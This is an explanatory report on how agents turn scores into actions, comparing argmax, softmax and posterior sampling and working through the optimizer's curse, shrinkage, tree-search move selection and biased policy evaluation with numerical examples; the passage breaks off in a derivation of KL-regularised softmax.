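# Argmax, softmax and posterior sampling as rules for choosing an action

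## The last step of a decision: from scores to an action

An agent that chooses among several actions has to estimate how good each would be, then turn those estimates into one action. A choice rule is a procedure for the second step, and three such rules recur across statistics, machine learning and psychology. Argmax, also called greedy choice, takes the action with the highest score. Softmax, also called Boltzmann exploration, picks an action at random with probability proportional to exp(β × score), where β sets how strongly high scores dominate. Posterior sampling draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs about the world and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. It is also called Thompson sampling, after William R. Thompson, who proposed it in 1933.

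An evaluator is anything that assigns a score to each available action, such as a value function in a game-playing program, a reward model that grades a chatbot's answers, a physics simulator, or a doctor's beliefs about two drugs. The scores alone don't determine what the agent does. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent learning by trial and error, even with an estimate of every action's value, must still choose between taking the action that looks best and trying another to improve the estimate. Psychologists make the same distinction when they model behaviour. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* fitted 21 models to the behaviour of people and neural networks playing a gambling task. Each model combined a learning rule, which updates the values, with a choice rule, which converts the values into choice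 probabilities.

*Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* introduces the everyday choice of where to eat as the "restaurant problem". Suppose three visitors to a city have the same guide, which scores the three restaurants near their hotel at 7, 6 and 5. The first visitor uses argmax and eats at the restaurant scored 7 every night. The second uses softmax with β = 1 and goes to the 7 on about 67 nights in a hundred, the 6 on 24 and the 5 on 9. (With β = 5, the 7 would be chosen on more than 99 nights in a hundred.) The third uses posterior sampling and cannot choose from the scores alone. This visitor also needs to know how uncertain each score is, for instance whether the 6 is based on three hundred reviews or on two.

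The rules differ in the information they use. Argmax needs one score per action and uses only the order of the scores. Softmax also needs one score per action, but it uses the size of the gaps between scores, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Posterior sampling needs a whole distribution of beliefs.

The choice of rule also affects how much a small change in a score matters. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compares softmax at β = 1 with ε-greedy, a variant of argmax that takes a random action with small probability ε, here 0.1. With two actions scored 4.90 and 5.10, ε-greedy takes the first with probability 0.05 and softmax takes it with probability 0.45. If errors of 0.15 raise the first score to 5.05 and lower the second to 4.95, the probability of taking the first action rises to 0.95 under ε-greedy but only to about 0.53 under softmax.

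### Scores, true values and errors

Each action a has a score s(a) and a true value v(a), which is what the action is worth on average when the agent takes it. The score's error is e(a) = s(a) − v(a). A restaurant that the guide scores at 7 and whose meals are worth 6 on average has an error of +1. The choice rule takes action a with probability p(a), and these probabilities sum to 1. Argmax puts p(a) = 1 on a single action (ties aside), and softmax gives every action some probability above zero. Under any rule, the agent's expected true value is Σ p(a) v(a), the average of the true values weighted by how often the rule takes each action. *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) uses μ for the true value, μ with a hat for the score, which is an estimated mean there, and p for the choice probability.

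The error in the chosen action's score is the amount by which the agent overestimates that action. A rule that favours high scores also favours actions with positive errors, so argmax tends to choose an overestimated action even when every score is unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The size of this effect depends on where the errors come from, and three sources behave differently enough to need separate names.

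Random noise is error that would average out to zero if the agent could score the same action many times, each time from new data. It comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. For an action that either succeeds or fails, Murphy gives the typical error as roughly the square root of m(1 − m)/N, where m is the estimated success rate and N is the number of tries. The typical error is about 0.015 for an action with 600 successes in 1,000 tries, and about 0.22, or about fourteen times larger, for an action with 2 successes in 5 tries.

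Systematic bias does not average out. A restaurant guide that inflates its advertisers' ratings will inflate them again next year, however many meals its inspectors eat. In machine learning, the usual case is a reward function that leaves out something the designer cares about. Murphy illustrates it with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an agent whose designer rewards it for making paper clips and forgets to add any constraints. Even if the agent estimates its reward perfectly, that reward differs from what the designer wanted, and more data about the reward will not fix this. Milder biases do wear off, though sometimes slowly. *Exploration and Exploitation* describes agents whose designers set their initial estimates high so that untried actions look attractive, and warns that such an agent can keep treating actions as good for a long time without real evidence.

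Another kind of error grows in unfamiliar regions. *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that an agent has good estimates for the actions it has tried many times and very poor ones for the actions it has hardly tried. With a short list of actions, this is just sampling noise, which is larger for actions with fewer samples. It becomes a separate problem when the evaluator generalises, as a neural network does, and gives confident-looking scores to actions unlike anything in its data. The errors in those scores can be large, and similar actions tend to share them, so scoring more actions of the same sort does not cancel them out. Data from the unfamiliar region would help, but an agent that avoids the region never collects any.

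A real evaluator can have all of these errors at once, and a bare score gives no hint of which one dominates.

### Prior and posterior

Unlike the other two rules, posterior sampling works from a probability distribution that represents the agent's uncertainty. The prior is the agent's distribution over what might be true before it has seen any data, and the posterior is its distribution afterward. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed data, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, so hypotheses that predicted the data well gain probability. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts that Thompson's own setting was a medical trial in which the doctor wants good outcomes for the patients and also wants to learn which treatment is best.

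When an action can only succeed or fail, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe the agent's beliefs about its success rate with two counts, α and β. (This β is unrelated to the β of softmax.) Both counts start at 1 if the agent considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The posterior mean, which is the agent's best single estimate of the success rate, is α/(α + β), and the distribution narrows as the counts grow. With those starting counts, an action with 2 successes and 3 failures has α = 3 and β = 4, so its posterior mean is 3/7, or about 0.43. This is slightly closer to one half than the raw success rate of 0.40 because of the prior.

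Russo and colleagues use a three-action example to show what the extra information changes. The agent has tried two actions a thousand times each and the third only five times. The table compares their figures for argmax and posterior sampling with softmax probabilities at β = 10, calculated for this report from the raw success rates.

| Action | Tries | Successes | Argmax | Softmax (β = 10) | Posterior sampling |
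|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 0.11 | about 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Actions 2 and 3 have the same success rate so far, so softmax gives them the same probability at any β. But the agent is nearly certain that action 2 is worse than action 1, while it knows very little about action 3. Posterior sampling takes each action with the probability that it is best, given the data, so it almost never takes action 2 but keeps trying action 3 about one time in six.

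The agent's beliefs can also be wrong, because a posterior describes uncertainty only within the agent's model of the world and does not reflect anything the model leaves out. Russo and colleagues simulated a commuter learning travel times on a road network where delays on neighbouring roads are correlated. A commuter who wrongly treated the delays as independent did substantially worse than one with the correct model, although both used posterior sampling. Of the errors above, a posterior accounts well for random noise, accounts for unfamiliar regions only as far as the model does, and misses any bias the model cannot represent.

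### One decision or many

Rules can be compared by their regret, which is the value an agent gives up by not taking the truly best action. For one choice, regret is v(best) − v(chosen), and for many choices it is the sum of these differences. If three actions succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an agent that always takes the worst one loses 0.2 successes per round on average, or 200 over a thousand rounds. The agent cannot compute its own regret because it does not know the true values, but an analyst who runs a simulation can.

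The rule with the lowest regret depends on whether the agent chooses once or chooses repeatedly and learns in between. For a single decision, suppose that the scores are posterior means from a sound model. The agent's expected value is then Σ p(a) s(a), where p(a) is the probability that the rule picks action a and s(a) is that action's score. This is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the largest score, and argmax is at least as good as any rule that randomises. In the example with three actions, an agent with one choice left expects 0.60 from argmax and about 0.57 from posterior sampling, because posterior sampling picks an action with a mean of 0.43 nearly a fifth of the time. If the scores are biased or come from a poor model, the largest score may belong to a bad action, and argmax is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the other rules.

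When the agent has many choices ahead, trying action 3 can be worthwhile. There is an 18% chance that action 3 is better than action 1, and in that case its success rate averages about 0.69. An agent that discovered this would gain about 0.09 successes on each later choice, which over a thousand rounds outweighs a few poor tries. An agent using argmax will probably never discover it. Russo and colleagues show how such an agent can get stuck on an inferior action, using the actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the agent starts with the worst action and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises above the 0.5 it still assigns to the two untried ones. It repeats the action, the estimate settles near the true 0.7, and the agent never has a reason to switch.

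Wilson and colleagues developed the Horizon Task to test how the number of remaining choices affects decisions. A player sees a few payouts from two slot machines and then makes either one free choice or six. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that a player with only one choice cannot benefit from what they learn from it, whereas a player with six can use an early choice to learn about the lesser-known machine. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, ran the task with about 300 younger and older adults. Both groups valued information more and chose more randomly when six choices remained. As a result, the younger adults picked the better machine less often on the first free choice of a long game than on the only free choice of a short one.

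The optimal strategy, which Phelps and colleagues also cite, contains no randomness for either length of game. The best player adds a bonus to the score of the lesser-known machine, worth 0 units of payout with one choice left and 3 with six, and then picks the machine with the higher total. This is argmax with the value of information included in the score, so an agent can explore without randomising. Calculating the right bonus is easy for two slot machines but, as Murphy notes, intractable for most larger problems. Softmax and posterior sampling are substitutes that require less computation, though they can differ a good deal in quality. In simulations with ten actions and a thousand rounds, *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) found higher total regret for softmax over posterior means than for posterior sampling.

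Many real problems involve more than one choice but fewer than a thousand. Russo and colleagues imagine a gambler who plays a machine with several levers while waiting for friends, without knowing when they will arrive. Searching for the best lever is generally worthwhile if the gambler expects far more plays than levers, but with fewer plays than levers it is better to settle on the best of the first few. They add that greedier rules usually do better than posterior sampling on problems that need little active exploration.

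The choice of rule can also depend on who is deciding. A patient in a clinical trial receives one treatment and wants the one that looks best now. For the doctors who run the trial, the same assignment is one of hundreds, and its result helps them choose treatments for later patients. Conventional trials avoid this conflict by splitting patients into equal groups, so only half get the better treatment. Kuleshov and Precup used data from a 2001–2002 trial of treatments for opioid addiction to simulate assigning patients with rules that learn as they go, including softmax. At least 50% more patients would have been treated successfully, and the doctors could still have identified the best treatment with high statistical confidence.

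## Argmax and the optimizer's curse

Argmax takes the action with the highest score. If several actions tie for the highest score, the program needs a separate rule for choosing among them, such as picking one at random or taking the first on the list.

Exact ties are rare when scores have many decimal places, but near-ties are common. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small change in the scores can move an action's probability under argmax from 1 to 0. ε-greedy was similarly unstable in Murphy's example with scores of 4.90 and 5.10.

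The highest score does not jump in this way. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best results. They point out that the maximum of two averages changes continuously as the averages change, with a kink where the two are equal. So if the scores are accurate, picking the worse of two nearly tied options loses almost no value. If the scores are inaccurate, options with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in true value, and a tiny change in the scores can lead to a much worse choice.

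### Why argmax is best for a single decision

Suppose an agent will act once, wants the highest expected true value, and has a correct posterior. If m(a) is the posterior mean of action a's true value, the expected true value under any choice rule is

V(p) = Σ p(a) m(a).

This weighted average cannot exceed the largest posterior mean, M, which argmax reaches. Any other rule falls short by Σ p(a)[M − m(a)]. With posterior means of 6, 5 and 2, an agent that picks uniformly at random expects 4.33, which is 1.67 less than under argmax. The shortfall is zero only when the agent randomises among actions that tie for the highest posterior mean.

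The proof works because expected value is linear in the choice probabilities. A linear function over a set of probability distributions always has a maximum at a corner, and each corner is a rule that takes one action with probability 1.

*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) reaches the same conclusion using regret. Expected regret is the value that an agent who knew the truth would obtain, minus V(p). The choice rule does not affect the first term, so minimising expected regret means maximising V(p), and only the posterior means matter. For a single decision with this goal, the width of the posterior, which posterior sampling uses and argmax ignores, is irrelevant. An action certain to be worth 6 is as good as one equally likely to be worth 3 or 9.

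Each assumption in the proof can fail. An agent that chooses repeatedly and always takes the top score can get stuck on a poor action. If the environment responds to the choice probabilities, m(a) changes with p and V(p) is no longer linear. The goal may be something other than expected value. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) considers a decision-maker who wants to improve how treatments are assigned and wants the improvement to pass a later significance test. The best policies for this pair of goals are randomised. Staying close to the random assignment that produced the test data makes the estimate of the improvement less noisy, which is worth some loss in expected value.

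The assumption that fails most often is that the scores are correct posterior means. Most evaluators produce raw estimates, which makes argmax subject to the optimizer's curse.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed what happens when a decision-maker takes noisy estimates at face value and chooses the option with the highest one. In an example like theirs, an executive commissions a $50,000 study of several investments when finding their true values would cost millions. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error would average zero over many repetitions of the study, the executive should expect to be disappointed by the chosen investment.

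Their first example has three actions that are all worth 0 (reprinted in Ben-Haim, 2019, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*). Each score equals the true value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any single score averages 0, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an agent that picks the action with the highest score overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. This average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so it would be 8.5 if the standard deviation were 10.

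The effect grows with the number of actions. If F(x) is the probability that one score is below x, then the highest of n independent scores is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ, because all n scores must be below x. With three actions, the chance that every score is below the true value of 0 is only 1 in 8. Averaging the highest score over this distribution gives the following figures.

| Number of equally good actions | Average winning score, in standard deviations of the noise |
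|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 actions to 100 adds 0.97, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73, so each tenfold increase adds a little less than the last. This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare.

The overestimate does not require equal true values or normal noise. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for any unbiased scores. Let a* be the action with the highest score and b the action with the highest true value. Then

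s(a*) − v(a*) ≥ s(a*) − v(b) ≥ s(b) − v(b).

The first inequality holds because no action is worth more than b, and the second because no action scores higher than a*. The right-hand side is the error in b's score. Since b doesn't depend on the noise, that error averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. Its average is strictly positive whenever noise can change which action scores highest. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the effect to overfitting in machine learning, where a model chosen for its low error on the training data usually has a higher error on new data. A learning algorithm that takes a maximum inside each update can pass the same bias into its later scores.

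The size of the overestimate depends on how close the actions' values are. Smith and Winkler also considered three actions worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with noise of standard deviation 1. The figures in their 2006 paper came from a faulty simulation and made the problem look much milder than it is. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed the error.

| Gap between neighbouring actions (Δ) | Average overestimate, as first published | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best action |
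|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

When the gap is as large as the noise, the agent picks the best action nearly three times in four but still overestimates the value of its choice by more than half a standard deviation.

The effect is smaller when the actions share errors. Suppose that two actions are equally good and that each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by an amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high with probability 0.75, so the winning score is too high by 0.5d on average. If the errors always have opposite signs, one score is always too high, so the winning score is too high by d. If the errors are always the same, the winning score is too high half the time and too low half the time, so its average error is zero. Smith and Winkler give the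 example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all depend on the same estimate of how much oil is there. A wrong estimate raises or lowers every plan's score and does little to favour one over another.

### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the scores as noisy evidence and combine them with a prior. In the simplest version, the true values of the available actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The posterior mean is then

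m(a) = w × s(a) + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w measures how reliable the score is. It is close to 1 when the true values vary much more than the noise, and close to 0 when they vary much less. If restaurants in a city average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the guide's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, then w = 1/2 and a restaurant scored 7 has a posterior mean of 6.

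The raw score needs adjusting even though it is unbiased for a given true value. If inspectors repeatedly visited a restaurant worth 6, their scores would average 6, but the visitor knows the score and wants the true value. Among restaurants scored 7 in this city, those worth 6 that got a lucky review outnumber those worth 8 that got an unlucky one, because many more restaurants are worth 6. The posterior mean takes this into account.

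If the prior and the noise model are correct, an agent that chooses the action with the highest posterior mean m(a) has no expected disappointment. The scores determine every m(a), and therefore which action a* has the highest, so learning that a* won adds no information. The expected true value v(a*) given the scores is therefore m(a*), and the average of m(a*) − v(a*) is zero. This holds for any number of actions, and for correlated errors if the posterior accounts for the correlation.

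If ten actions have true values drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest score then averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Shrinking it toward the prior mean of 0 halves that average to 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen action. An agent that reports the raw score therefore overestimates the value of its choice by 1.09 on average.

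In this example, shrinkage corrects the reported value but doesn't change which action the agent chooses. When every action has the same prior mean and reliability, the formula applies the same increasing function to every score, which preserves their order.

The order can change when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the city's restaurants again average 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Restaurant A scores 6 with a typical error of 0.5, and restaurant B scores 7 with a typical error of 2. The weights are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the posterior means are 5.8 for A and 5.4 for B. Argmax picks B if it uses the raw scores and A if it uses the posterior means.

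A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the curse with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels include noise from the difference of two 20-sided dice, and read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the box with the highest label expects 60 coins and gets 45, five fewer than the accurately labeled box holds. The noise leads to a worse choice as well as an inflated estimate.

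### Where the prior comes from

The guarantee of no expected disappointment depends on the prior being correct. In the example with ten actions, the true values have a standard deviation of 1. An agent that believes the standard deviation is 2 uses a weight of 0.8, estimates the value of its choice at about 1.74 on average and receives 1.09. An agent that believes the standard deviation is 0.5 uses a weight of 0.2, estimates about 0.44 and also receives 1.09. Both choose the same action as an agent with the correct prior, but on average the first overestimates its value by 0.65 and the second underestimates it by the same amount. If some scores are more reliable than others, a wrong prior can also change which action the agent chooses.

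In practice, one can estimate the prior from the scores themselves. Berman and colleagues test a version that shrinks each product's result toward the average of all the products, by an amount that depends on how much more the results vary than noise alone would explain. They warn that the estimate of the prior is noisy when there are few actions. Shrinkage can also undervalue an action that is far better than the rest. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so that the method can shrink some estimates more than others.

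Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from and describes an alternative that doesn't need them. The agent sets a floor, which is the lowest true value it would accept. It then chooses the action whose score could be wrong by the largest multiple of its typical error before the true value fell below the floor. With a floor of 5, restaurant A can be wrong by 2 typical errors and restaurant B by only 1, so the agent picks A. With a floor of 6.5, A's score is already too low, so the agent picks B. This method requires the agent to choose a floor instead of a prior, and it still needs a typical error for each score.

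### The final move in tree search

Game-playing programs face the problem of unequal reliability every time they move. Monte Carlo tree search estimates the value of each move by running many simulated continuations from it. While searching, the program usually decides which move to examine next with a rule that *Learning to Play* (2026) presents as one of the most popular, called UCT. It picks the move with the highest value of

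w/n + C × √(ln N / n),

where w is the number of simulated wins after the move, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries and C is a constant. The first term is the move's win rate and the second is a bonus for moves with few tries, much like the bonus for the lesser-known slot machine in the Horizon Task.

When time runs out, the program has to play a real move, and exploration no longer has any value. Programs usually play the move with the most visits (*Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS*, 2026), even though the move with the highest win rate is the obvious choice.

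Suppose one move has won 440 of 800 simulations and another has won 7 of 10. Their win rates are 55% and 70%, with typical errors of about 2 and 14 percentage points. If the true win rates of moves in such positions average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, shrinkage lowers the two estimates to about 54% and 52%, so the most visited move is the better choice. Choosing by visit count gives the same answer without a prior, because UCT gives many visits only to moves that keep winning as the evidence builds up. UCT would examine the second move next, since it has both the higher win rate and the larger bonus, so a longer search will reveal if that move really is better.

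The evidence on this choice is consistent with the noise explanation. *DyRo-MCTS* (2025) applied tree search to scheduling jobs in a workshop where new jobs keep arriving. Choosing by visits significantly outperformed choosing by average value, and the paper suggests that rare, very high rewards had distorted some of the averages. *A Monte Carlo Tree Search approach to QAOA* (2024) used tree search to find schedules for a quantum optimisation algorithm. When the researchers removed the noise from the rewards, choosing by visits seemed to give consistently worse schedules than choosing by average value. This is modest evidence, with only 15 runs per noise setting, but the result is expected because an agent that chooses by visit counts when the values contain no noise discards information.

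### Disappointment and regret

An agent can choose the right action and still badly overestimate its value. In Smith and Winkler's first example, the three actions are equally good, so the agent's regret is zero whichever it takes, yet the overestimate is largest in this case. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues similarly in the 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the decisions may be fine even though the estimate of their results is too optimistic.

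Berman and colleagues relate overestimation to regret with an identity. Let a* be the chosen action, b the truly best one, s(a) an action's score and v(a) its true value. The agent overestimates its chosen action by s(a*) − v(a*). The winning score exceeds the best available true value by s(a*) − v(b), which can be negative. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the regret, v(b) − v(a*). For example, if the best action is worth 10 and scores 9, while another is worth 8 and scores 11, the agent chooses the second. It overestimates its choice by 3, the winning score exceeds the best available value by 1, and the regret is 2.

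Methods that remove the overestimate can increase regret. Sample splitting, a common method, uses half the data to choose a winner and the other half to estimate the winner's value. The estimate is unbiased because the luck that helped the winner in the first half does not carry over to the second. But the agent chooses with only half the evidence. Suppose a company tests two versions of a product on 50 people each, and the true difference between them is 0.2 standard deviations of individual outcomes. By the formula in *Valuing Winners*, if the company uses all the data, it picks the worse version about 16% of the time, and its average regret is 0.032. With sample splitting, it picks the worse version about 24% of the time, and its average regret rises to 0.048, but it avoids an average overestimate of about 0.048.

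In their simulations, Berman and colleagues compared plain argmax on all the data with nine ways of correcting the estimate. No method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting, which uses one half of the data to choose a version and the other to estimate its performance, then swaps the halves and averages the results, gave the least biased estimates when the versions were equally good. They recommended plain argmax for minimizing regret in every setting where the versions differed, including simulations calibrated to a commercial testing platform. A company can also choose with all the data and correct the estimate afterward.

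The correction matters most when the company will use the estimate for another decision. If switching to a new version has a cost, the company has to know whether the winner is better by enough to justify that cost. An inflated score can lead it to switch when it should have kept its existing product. This resembles the problem with the gold coins, since the existing product usually has a long record and the new versions have only a short trial. Berman and colleagues note, however, that correcting the bias often makes the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that the company can no longer tell whether switching is worthwhile.

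### Biased models that pass the usual checks

Random noise is easier to deal with than systematic error, because more data or a fresh sample will expose it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies evaluators that are fitted models with systematic errors. Researchers often fit a model to past data, use it to find a better policy, and then use a model of the same kind to estimate how much the policy will help. They defend the estimate by pointing out that the model is accurate and stable on new data, that past assignments were random, that the family of models is flexible enough to contain the truth, or that they used separate data for choosing and evaluating. The paper constructs two cases in which such safeguards fail.

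In the first case, the benefit of a dose between 0 and 1 rises in a straight line until just before the maximum dose, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data on randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is at a dose of 0.99, the line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But argmax picks a dose of 1, where the line predicts 99.5% of the peak benefit and the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data does not help, because both halves produce the same line. Shrinking the slope does not help either, because any rising line is highest at a dose of 1. The analysis lacks a different safeguard, a model family that includes the true dose-benefit curve.

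All the safeguards hold in the second case. A refugee's employment outcome depends on a personal characteristic x, with an effect of size b, but not on whether the refugee goes to city A or city B. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data show that outcomes rise with x in B but contain little evidence about A. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to keep a model stable. The fitted model attributes half the effect to x in general and half to x in B, and so predicts that a low x lowers outcomes less in A. The resulting policy sends refugees with below-average x to A, and the model overestimates the average outcome by about 0.2 × b. A second model, fitted to separate data, makes the same error and so appears to confirm the predicted gain.

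Ridge regression is itself a form of shrinkage, equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero for each coefficient. The guarantee that shrinkage removes disappointment holds on average over worlds drawn from that prior, but not in this particular world, where the whole effect belongs to one coefficient and the two are barely distinguishable from the data. The analyst who picks the dose has regret equal to the entire benefit, while the one who assigns refugees has none, because both cities are equally good. In both cases argmax selects an action in a region where data are scarce or the model fits badly, and a planner that searches more thoroughly will find such regions more reliably.

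Bastani and colleagues tested how large the effect could be by simulating a programme that assigns refugees to 43 locations. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to place 1,000 more. No assignment could raise expected employment in the simulation, yet the method from a well-known 2018 study of refugee matching produced estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues also reviewed 55 papers in *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of an optimised policy. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used the same fitted model to choose the policy and to evaluate it.

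The simulation shows that this method can produce a large estimated gain where none exists, but it doesn't settle whether refugee matching works. One way to evaluate a new policy without relying on the model's predictions is to use only past refugees who happened to go where the policy would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. This estimate is unbiased when the past assignment probabilities are known, but very noisy with 43 locations. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach and several refinements of it to refugee matching in the United States. The estimated gains were similar in size across all the methods and statistically significant in most cases.

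## Softmax: sampling by exponentiated score

An agent that uses softmax picks action a with probability

p(a) = exp(β × s(a)) / Σ exp(β × s(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b. The exponential gives each action a positive weight, even if its score is negative, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many authors write the rule with a temperature T = 1/β, so a higher temperature means more random choices.

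The table applies the formula to the restaurants scored 7, 6 and 5. The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), which measures how random the choice is. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n actions are equally likely.

| β | Scored 7 | Scored 6 | Scored 5 | Average score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 6.00 | 1.10 |
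| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 6.32 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 6.58 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6.85 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 6.99 | 0.04 |

As β grows, the rule approaches argmax, with actions tied for the top score sharing the probability equally. A negative β favours low scores. For any finite β, the probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so softmax avoids the jumps that argmax makes near a tie. With two actions, changing the gap between their scores by 0.1 points moves either probability by at most 0.025 × |β|.

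### Only the gaps matter

Dividing one action's probability by another's cancels the sum in the formula and leaves

p(a) / p(b) = exp(β × [s(a) − s(b)]).

Adding 100 to every score therefore leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the scores changes them. If the guide marks the same restaurants out of 100 instead of 10, they score 70, 60 and 50, and a visitor with β = 1 goes to the best one more than 99.99% of the time.

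A value of β means little without the scale of the scores. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, suggest interpreting β by considering two actions whose scores differ by one point. At β = 5, the better action is exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. Doubling β squares these odds.

The odds between two actions also do not depend on which other actions are available. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce took this property as an axiom in 1959 and derived the softmax formula from it (Train, 2009, *Logit*). Economists call the property independence from irrelevant alternatives and the formula the logit model.

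The axiom fails when two actions are nearly identical. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to choose a train or a yellow bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. Softmax gives all three the same probability, so the train's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A traveller who doesn't care about a bus's colour would still take the train half the time.

Duplicates can make a poor action the most likely choice. If the guide lists the restaurant scored 5 under ten names, a visitor with β = 1 eats there on about 50% of nights and at the best restaurant on 37%. Argmax is unaffected, because copying an action does not raise its score.

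The same thing happens when there are many different mediocre actions. Suppose one action beats N others that all have the same score by g points. Softmax gives the best action a probability of one half when exp(β × g) = N, or β = ln(N)/g. With a million others and a gap of one point, this requires a β of about 13.8. At β = 1, the agent would choose the best action about three times in a million.

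### An entropy bonus

Argmax maximises the expected score, Σ p(a) s(a). Softmax maximises a different quantity, which adds a bonus for randomness:

Σ p(a) s(a) + (1/β) × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy. To find the maximum, introduce a multiplier λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

s(a) − (1/β) × [ln p(a) + 1] + λ = 0.

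Rearranging gives ln p(a) = β × s(a) + a constant, and exponentiating gives softmax. Softmax is the only maximum because the entropy term makes the objective strictly concave. For the three restaurants at β = 1, the objective is 7 + 0 = 7 for argmax, 6 + 1.10 = 7.10 for a uniform choice, and 6.58 + 0.83 = 7.41 for softmax.

Softmax is therefore also the most random rule that achieves a given average score. Franke and Degen illustrate this with actions scored 0, 0.5 and 1 and a required average of 0.75. Probabilities of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.65 meet this requirement and have an entropy of 0.887. Softmax at β ≈ 1.67 also meets it, with probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62 and a higher entropy of 0.901.

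This derivation doesn't explain why an agent should want entropy. Franke and Degen suggest that scores may change over time, so an agent that varies its choices will notice the change sooner. They acknowledge that entropy is a debatable measure of useful variety. In the bus example, for instance, a second bus raises the maximum entropy without giving the traveller anything new to learn.

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, instead attribute randomness to the effort that deliberation takes. An antelope fleeing a predator, for example, doesn't have time to compare every escape route. In their model, an agent starts with habitual choice probabilities and must expend effort to change them. They assume that the effort of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps and is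 larger for less probable results. These assumptions force the effort to be proportional to −ln(probability). Narrowing down to a one-in-eight possibility takes three times as much effort as narrowing down to a one-in-two possibility, because it amounts to three successive halvings. A high β represents an agent for which deliberation takes little effort.

### Starting from a reference distribution

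Ortega and Braun's habitual probabilities are an example of a reference distribution, π₀, from which a soft rule starts before it applies the scores. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the choice probabilities p have moved from it:

KL(p‖π₀) = Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/π₀(a)].

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and infinite if p gives any probability to an action that π₀ rules out. Replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty of (1/β) × KL(p‖π₀) changes ln p(a) to ln[p(a)/π₀(a)] in the derivation above, so the best distribution is

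p(a) = π₀(a) × exp(β × s(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all actions.

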